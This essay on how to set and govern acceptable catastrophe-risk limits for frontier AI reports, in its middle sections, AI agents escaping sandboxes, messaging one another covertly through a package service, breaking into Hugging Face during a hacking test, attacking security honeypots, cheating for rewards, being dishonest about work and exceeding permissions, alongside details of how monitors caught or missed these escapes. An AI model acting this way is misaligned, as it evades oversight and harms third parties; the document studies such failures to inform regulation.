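HSE has a separate test for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure came from a political decision about the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged it barely tolerable after improvements.

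The two tests give very different limits for human extinction. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would just meet the individual test, because it exposes each person to the highest risk that HSE tolerates. If the permitted frequency in the second test falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed eight billion people would be tolerable only below 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE warns that this test applies directly only to major industrial sites, so the second figure isn't a usable standard. The comparison still shows that a limit on each person's risk doesn't depend on whether people die separately or all together.

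Britain's approach also has critics. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how engineers use such targets. For AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, but harder to evaluate reliably.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an activity as unacceptable if there is no reasonable safeguard that people could trust to work in practice. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, on this ground in 1967. HSE also treats a risk as unacceptable when experts are satisfied with the safeguards but society, through its democratic processes, is not. Both situations are rare in HSE's experience, but very capable AI could fit either one.

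### What people in the industry say the risk is

Leaders of AI companies have stated risks far above HSE's limits. On Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Amodei told an Axios conference that September that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Altman and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no figure.

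Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10% within the next decade". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

These figures cover different periods, so a comparison with HSE's limits requires a yearly rate. If the chance is the same every year and adds up to P over T years, then

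yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Musk named no period, so the table generously spreads his figure over a century. Hinton's estimate is the one reported in The Korea Times.

| Who | Stated chance of extinction | Yearly equivalent | Multiple of HSE's 1 in 10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 20%, over an assumed 100 years | about 1 in 450 | 22 |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% within 30 years | 1 in 285 to 1 in 135 | 35 to 74 |
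| Hubinger | Above 10% within 10 years | above 1 in 95 | more than 105 |

These are personal guesses about the whole industry, while HSE's limit applies to one activity. Many researchers are more optimistic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, so most did not. But an estimate one-tenth of Musk's would still be about twice the limit.

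The people at risk would be better off if all developers stopped, so the common argument that rivals would build the same thing anyway doesn't give them a reason to accept the danger, though it may justify a company's choice.

### A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives

The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

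A 1 in 100 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. If that chance recurred every year, the expected toll would exceed the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. At an annual chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, about two thirds of the number killed on the world's roads. At 1 in a million, it is 8,000 a year.

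The developer in the invented application doesn't know which of these figures applies, so it can't calculate the expected deaths. If "catastrophe" in the application means extinction, a true risk of 1 in a million implies 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in 150 implies 53 million.

Counting expected deaths also equates a 1% chance of extinction with the certain loss of 80 million people. The two are very different, because the survivors of a disaster that killed 80 million could mourn, rebuild and change their laws, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

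Derek Parfit illustrated the difference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the second war would kill only 80 million more than the first. Parfit nonetheless thought the gap between the two wars was much greater than the gap between peace and the first war, because extinction would also end everything that later generations might have done. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom suggests that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. If those lives are counted, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of at least 10^14 lives, more than a million times the 80 million.

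Not everyone counts people who would never be born. *Moral Problems of Population* (Narveson 1973) argues that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On this view, nobody is wronged by never existing. A regulator doesn't have to settle this dispute to refuse a 1% risk of extinction, because 80 million expected deaths is reason enough. The dispute matters more at very low risks, where a benefit to living people could outweigh the expected deaths among them.

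### Who could decide

#### Company boards

A developer's board can see confidential evidence and withdraw a model within hours, and the company's staff understand the model better than anyone else. But the company's shareholders profit from release, and the people at risk didn't choose the board's members. Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that one of the companies they assessed had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept.

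Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, argues that companies should not decide alone how much risk societies accept. She writes, "Companies produce, while governments have the duty of care."

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there.

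The American government has nevertheless left much of the decision with the companies. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that David Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary.

#### National regulators

A regulator can read trade secrets, employ specialists and give reasons that a court can review. It can also consult before deciding, as HSE did when it published its criteria in draft in 1999 and received more than 150 responses. But officials aren't elected, and expertise in testing models doesn't qualify them to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a new medicine. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts and a public consultation, started from the problem that nobody had settled which thresholds were appropriate or how to set them.

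#### Legislatures

Voters can remove legislators who accept too much risk, and a legislature can bind every company in the country. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti welcomes a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban. But bills from individual MPs seldom become law. Legislators also answer only to their own voters, and a party that wants growth before the next election may discount a danger that would come later.

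#### International bodies

Only an international body could represent most of the people at risk, but none currently has the authority to accept the risk on their behalf, and the existing bodies represent people unevenly. In the UN Security Council, which discussed AI in September 2026, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes the meeting because the only speakers besides national representatives were technology executives and Yoshua Bengio, and nobody spoke for civil society. An agency of the kind Finland and Norway propose would be a better forum, but it would work only if the United States and China obeyed it.

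#### The public

A referendum would let citizens decide directly, but a yes-or-no vote is better for deciding whether to ban or allow something than for choosing an acceptable probability of harm. A citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group time to hear and debate evidence. It can reasonably judge how much risk a society should bear for which benefits, but it would be a poor judge of whether a particular safeguard works.

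*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a global assembly, independent of both laboratories and governments, set the speed of development. Governments would have to agree to follow its decisions. In Ireland, after an assembly recommended changing the law on abortion, parliament called a referendum and voters approved the change in 2018. In France, however, the government weakened many of the proposals of a 150-member climate convention, although President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered.

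### What the public has said so far

Pollsters usually ask Americans how fast AI should develop or how they feel about it. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question about feelings since 2021. A Harris poll for Axios, covered in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), asked how fast companies should develop AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked directly about a pause, in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

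| Poll | Adults asked | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 | Does increased use of AI in daily life make you feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited", or both equally? | 9%, 52% and 37% |
| Harris, in AURN News, May 2025 | 2,123 | Companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" | 77% agreed |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | "Immediate pause until safety is proven" | Just under two thirds in favour |
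| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | "Heavily regulated development" | Nearly three quarters in favour |

The last two results overlap. More than a third of respondents must have supported both a pause and continued development under heavy regulation, so support for a pause is weaker than it looks. Another question separated the options better. 30% said nobody should ever develop AI that far exceeds the best humans. About a third wanted it developed only after somebody confirms that people can control it and make it safe, which is close to an affirmative safety requirement. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business or as quickly as possible.

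Before answering, respondents read that AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". They also read about "enormous benefits". A different description might have produced different answers. Respondents who scored well on a test of their knowledge of what AI can do were warier than those who scored badly, but 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development.

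In the same poll, the top three answers to who should decide were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. In a Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters, respondents wanted AI development to go slowly but didn't know who should direct it.

More recent polls also show a preference for slowing down. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% of adults think AI is developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About half of Republicans chose "too fast", compared with 66% who said AI was advancing too quickly in a YouGov (2026) poll a few months earlier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. This is consistent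 with the support for a pause "until safety is proven", because many people may expect the proof to come soon.

None of these polls asked what yearly chance of catastrophe people would accept, and people may dislike the pace of AI for reasons other than catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which extinction moved respondents least and threats to jobs and children moved them most. The polls support caution, but a regulator can't use them to choose between a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

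Citizens' assemblies haven't set a number for acceptable risk either. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* brought together 40 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for Britain, which could consider how much risk is acceptable.

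### "Society must decide"

OpenAI agrees that the choice isn't its own. In its statement of 30 November, it wrote that "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should exceed people. Altman wrote much the same in an accompanying post, reproduced by NDTV Profit. The company added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

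But OpenAI didn't say who speaks for society or what would happen in the meantime. Its leaders took a similar position in 2023, writing that people should set the limits of such systems democratically, The Decoder reported. They admitted that they didn't know how to design a process for this. Unless a government creates one, each company will keep accepting the risk by default whenever it trains a stronger model.

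Governments could divide the decision, as Britain did with Canvey Island. A citizens' assembly would consider which benefits justify which risks, the legislature would set the limit, and a regulator would judge whether a given model met it. The developer would supply the evidence but have no say over the standard. Foreigners would still have no vote, though the legislature could give their deaths the same weight as those of its own citizens.

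HSE's figures give some indication of how such a process might treat the invented application, whose developer can only put the yearly risk of catastrophe "below 1 in 100". If catastrophe means extinction, that risk might be 100 times the most that HSE tolerates for a member of the public. If it means an accident that kills 1,000 people somewhere in the world, each person's risk is negligible, at no more than about 1 in 800 million, but the accident could still be 50 times as likely as HSE's limit allows for events that kill 50 or more.

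## Whether delay produces the missing evidence

A refusal, cap or pause keeps a risky model out of use only while it lasts. If development then resumes on the same evidence, the halt has only delayed both the risk and the benefits. A long halt is therefore hard to justify unless safety becomes easier to show in that time.

### The case for taking time

Much safety research can be done on today's models, which already deceive people, cheat on tests and break into computers. Researchers still have much to learn about why. Amodei, who wants a slower pace but not a pause, calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He compares studying the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

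That comparison also supports his opponents' argument. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2028 from those of 2026. Tests on existing models can show that a safety method fails, since a method that can't stop today's models from cheating is unlikely to stop stronger ones, but they can't show that a method will keep working. For now this favours delay, because the known methods still fail on existing models, as Christiano and Wiblin concluded.

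### The case that delay stores up trouble

Opponents of a halt reply that the most useful evidence comes from building and using stronger models. Some dangerous behaviour appears only once a model is capable enough, and researchers who have never seen it don't know what to test for.

They also argue that developers could keep buying chips and collecting ideas during a halt, then use everything at once when it ended. Suppose a developer's chips double every year and, as in the compute cap example, each operation achieves three times as much as it did the year before. The effective computing available for each year's model then grows sixfold annually, reaching 6 times the starting amount after one year and 36 times after two. If a halt prevents the first of these models, the developer goes straight to the second.

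The model at the end of two years is no stronger than it would have been without the halt, but nobody has studied an intermediate model that might have given a warning. A regulator could reduce this danger by limiting the first training run after a halt to six times the size of the last one and requiring a review before the next. The regulator would need a good measure of algorithmic progress to do this, and developers with idle chips would press it to allow bigger steps.

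The objection is weaker against a slowdown than against a full pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Under a slowdown, developers still build the intermediate models, and researchers have more time with each one.

### The attack that led to the halts

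In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model for its own research. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of models that were supposed to work alone and offline started leaving one another messages in a service that supplied software packages, and also used the service to reach the internet.

In July OpenAI gave the experimental model a hacking test called ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day staff connected the agents' activity to the attack.

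Both sides can cite this incident. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for hundreds of separate test runs to organise themselves, which suggests that a stronger model was needed to reveal the danger. But in late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board, and the people who handled the July outage that followed didn't know what the messages meant. The company had also left its monitors off for this test. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had already used what it learned from the attack to improve them.

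So OpenAI already had an early warning and part of the remedy but had not used either. Its review of past agent activity since July has led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It found those incidents by examining what its existing models had done, without training a stronger one.

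### The halts of 2026

OpenAI halted training twice and withheld one finished model. Anthropic then postponed the start of its next model.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, work on products | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
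| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools for the most capable models | Services for customers, which run in separate environments | 11 days, until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Work on the same underlying model | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Smaller internal research | At least six weeks, from November to January |

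#### OpenAI in August

OpenAI announced the August halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped some work immediately after the attack, such as running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet. It resumed each kind of work only after checking that it was safe to do so. It also isolated risky work more strictly and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security.

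OpenAI did make a stronger claim of safety on 1 September, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It had built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none.

These results are weak evidence that the halt worked. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed the model's pre-training, so the two-week halt can't explain much of it. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of honeypot tests, so outsiders can't work out how low a failure rate the clean results support. Astra's tendency to recognise when it is being watched weakens the evidence further.

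Outside testers also got less favourable results. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra departed from its intended behaviour more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations at a significantly higher rate. The institute and OpenAI used different tests, so both findings could be accurate, but a regulator would still be unwise to accept the more favourable one.

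#### OpenAI in September

The next escape came on 20 September, three weeks after the large run restarted. An internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got through a gap in the network filters and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused similar work on its most capable models.

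During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, giving them source code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and escaped to the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the September escape.

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had ended its pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI claimed only that its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. It admits that future models may find other gaps. METR and Redwood Research, which had themselves found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, had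 not verified the repairs.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its work and exceeded its permissions more often than its predecessor. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, which may be related. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, finds it hard to train an agent that keeps working when it meets obstacles but stays within its limits.

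OpenAI kept the underlying model, planned to look for the cause, and said it would reward the right behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports wider monitoring and stricter filters, and that this was the company's first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. Neither InfoCity nor Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports any explanation of what went wrong with GPT-6.1.

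Rewarding honest reports may make a model more honest, or better at writing reports that look honest. Without knowing the cause, OpenAI can't easily tell which has happened.

#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pre-training without an incident prompting the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, monitoring and security, with over 100 more to follow. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it checks whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

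Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Until then, nobody can tell whether the delay will lead to a stronger safety claim.

Anthropic's delay is also a small test of the stored-progress objection. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. At the sixfold yearly growth assumed above, six weeks would store up about 23% more effective computing, and 11 days about 6%. None of the 2026 halts was long enough to cause a sudden jump, so they can't show what a pause of several years would do.

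### What the time bought

Delay can provide time to repair security, improve monitoring, or establish scientific grounds for trusting a model. The halts of 2026 clearly improved security and monitoring but did very little to establish scientific grounds for trust.

The clearest gain from delay is in security, but a regulator can't tell from 18,000 repairs how many flaws remain. Two teams searching independently can provide an estimate. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and the other finds 150, with 100 flaws on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the flaws on the second team's list, so its own 200 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 300. Together the teams found 250, leaving about 50 undiscovered. If their lists shared only 10 flaws, the same method would put the total at 3,000. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same AI tools and so miss the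 same flaws.

Monitoring also improved. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came eight days after the break-in. In September, the company's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the most serious cases within 30 minutes unless they could show the alarm was false.

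Monitoring that a company develops during a halt may also work less well on the models it trains afterwards. OpenAI's system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, then relies on automated investigators that read its actions and any available reasoning. Business Today reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that reading written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

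The scientific gains were smaller. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the July attack: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It has begun training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This is useful knowledge about known failures, but it gives a regulator little reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations.

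The halts lasted days or weeks, and engineers spent much of that time on repairs, so they don't show that delay is useless for the science. Greenblatt and Clymer had delays of years in mind. More research funding could shorten the time needed, though not in proportion to the increase.

### Deciding what counts as success before a halt begins

A company that waits until the end of a halt to define success will do so when the pressure to resume is strongest. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's summary of its statement. Anthropic has said it will judge its progress in January, but the published accounts of its delay do not include a measure of that progress.

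Anthropic took a better approach in the summer, when it paused some training after its models had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team it moved to security work had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old job. A regulator could set exit criteria for a whole company and have outsiders check the results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies should spend the extra time on serious preventative controls.

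The signs below are suggestions based on what went wrong in 2026.

| What the halt should buy | Sign of success | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired security | Outside testers with source code find no new escape route in two successive rounds | OpenAI's own agents found several; METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs |
| Better monitoring | Staff or software stop every staged escape within 30 minutes of the alert | About two and a half hours on 20 September |
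| Grounds for trust | The developer forecasts how often its next model will exceed its permissions, and an outside laboratory's measurements agree | OpenAI and Britain's institute reached conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra |

A forecast is a harder test than a clean record, because the developer has to understand its training methods well enough to predict a model it hasn't built. If OpenAI thinks it has found the cause of GPT-6.1's dishonesty, it could also test that explanation by training two small models, one with the suspected cause and one without, to see whether only the first is dishonest. If so, OpenAI would have an explanation that it could check in later models.

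Reading these signs also takes some judgement. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that interpreting any shared standard "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". But a regulator can check whether a run stopped within 30 minutes much more easily than whether a company is satisfied.

### The example application after a halt

Suppose the developer that can defend only a risk estimate of "below 1 in 100" stops for six weeks and does what Anthropic is doing. As in the one-year licence, it attributes 0.8 percentage points of the 1% to misuse by customers and 0.2 to theft or loss of control. If better security and monitoring halve the 0.2, the total falls to 0.9%, or about 1 in 111, which is still 90 times the limit.

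To reach 1 in 10,000, the developer has to cut the whole figure a hundredfold, and much of the remaining doubt concerns how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. A regulator could extend the halt a year at a time and check each year whether the developer's forecasts of its models' behaviour had become more accurate. If they hadn't improved after several years, the halt would still prevent harm, but the regulator could no longer justify it on the grounds that it would produce the missing evidence.

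## Whether a standard no developer meets survives

If no developer meets the limit for years, companies will want to sell their models, customers will want newer ones, and officials will have little progress to report. Someone will then propose changing the limit. Critics of affirmative safety requirements expect this to happen every time, in which case a strict rule would at best cause a delay.

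### Five ways to weaken a standard

A regulator or company can weaken a standard without repealing it. The table shows how each method could let the invented application through, and gives an example of an AI company doing something similar to its own rules.

| Method | Effect on the invented application | What a company did |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | The limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could survive and copy itself unaided as a trigger for stricter safeguards |
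| Redefine a term | "Catastrophe" comes to mean a million deaths instead of a thousand | In 2025 xAI decided that its honesty limit didn't cover a coding model |
| Move the deadline | The limit applies from 2030 | In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six |
| Accept weaker evidence | The developer's best guess counts as proof | In 2026 Google relied at first on tests of an earlier model |
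| Point to a rival | Only risk beyond that of rival models counts | In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a risky system |

The clearest case is xAI's. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding. Gallagher responds that loss of control is arguably a bigger risk with models that act on their own, as coding models do.

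Google's case depends on whether a model was new. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations after any material gain in performance. A spokesperson first said the earlier evaluations applied, then added that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model since the update.

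Some changes are more defensible. Anthropic (2026) publishes a history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The company extended the testing interval after finishing one round three days late, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. A change in May 2025 seems harder to defend. In the same month that it first put its Level 3 safeguards into use, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that Level 3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders.

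### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023), published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic wrote that higher levels might require "affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which it said was generally not possible at the time. It had therefore foreseen that it might be unable to meet its own standard, and it promised to pause if that happened. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

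In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced it on 24 February 2026.

| Question | Version 1.0, 2023 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards fall behind? | Pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" | The strictest measures become advice to the industry, and "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
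| Do rivals' models matter? | Danger from other models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one | Anthropic may partly justify going ahead by comparing its risk with the risk from rivals |
| What does the company have to show? | That it has met a listed set of safeguards | A "strong argument" that risk is contained, but only in some situations |

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until it can too.

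Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind. This is a serious gap because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but it is no longer required to do so.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

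The political climate had also turned against regulation, so Anthropic couldn't expect governments to impose the same rules on everyone. The higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point. Dropping a promise openly does less damage than keeping it only in name, because outsiders can at least see what they have lost.

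In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

#### What critics say

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this as evidence that companies can't be trusted to judge themselves against rules they wrote, though Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. She also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that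 reduce their returns.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Whether it did depends on how much weight people should have given to the warning that the policy might change. Either way, a regulator can't rely on a promise that the company may withdraw at the moment it becomes expensive.

The timing adds to the suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. The new policy came two weeks later. Anthropic did publish a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

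#### The threshold Anthropic has now met

Anthropic's new policy has already faced a test. It includes a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company described this threshold in its stock market filings. In an early November version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what current ones had done.

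The question had been close for months. Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the line by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

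Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause unless one of the two situations above applies. The company planned instead to log all critical development work, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, run ambitious security projects, and publish its findings for outside review. These measures are useful, but Anthropic's current delay of its next model is voluntary.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

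OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. Under the new version, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI set conditions on this adjustment. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The clause relies on the marginal-risk argument.

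The conditions are better than none, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The "more protective" condition is also easy to meet when the rival is reckless. If a careless company released a model with a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 50, OpenAI could release one with a risk of 1 in 60 and still be more protective, although that risk is more than 160 times the limit in the invented rule. If other companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

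Competition can also push standards up, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But the practices that spread were ones a company could adopt alone without losing much ground to competitors, and pausing development was not among them.

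### Car emissions after 1970

AI companies can drop their own rules when they like, but laws are harder to undo. The best-known American law to set a standard that industry could not yet meet is the Clean Air Act of 1970.

Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% from the levels allowed in 1970 by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. The resulting limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. No manufacturer could then build a car for ordinary sale that met them, and a company risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold without certification, more than most new cars cost.

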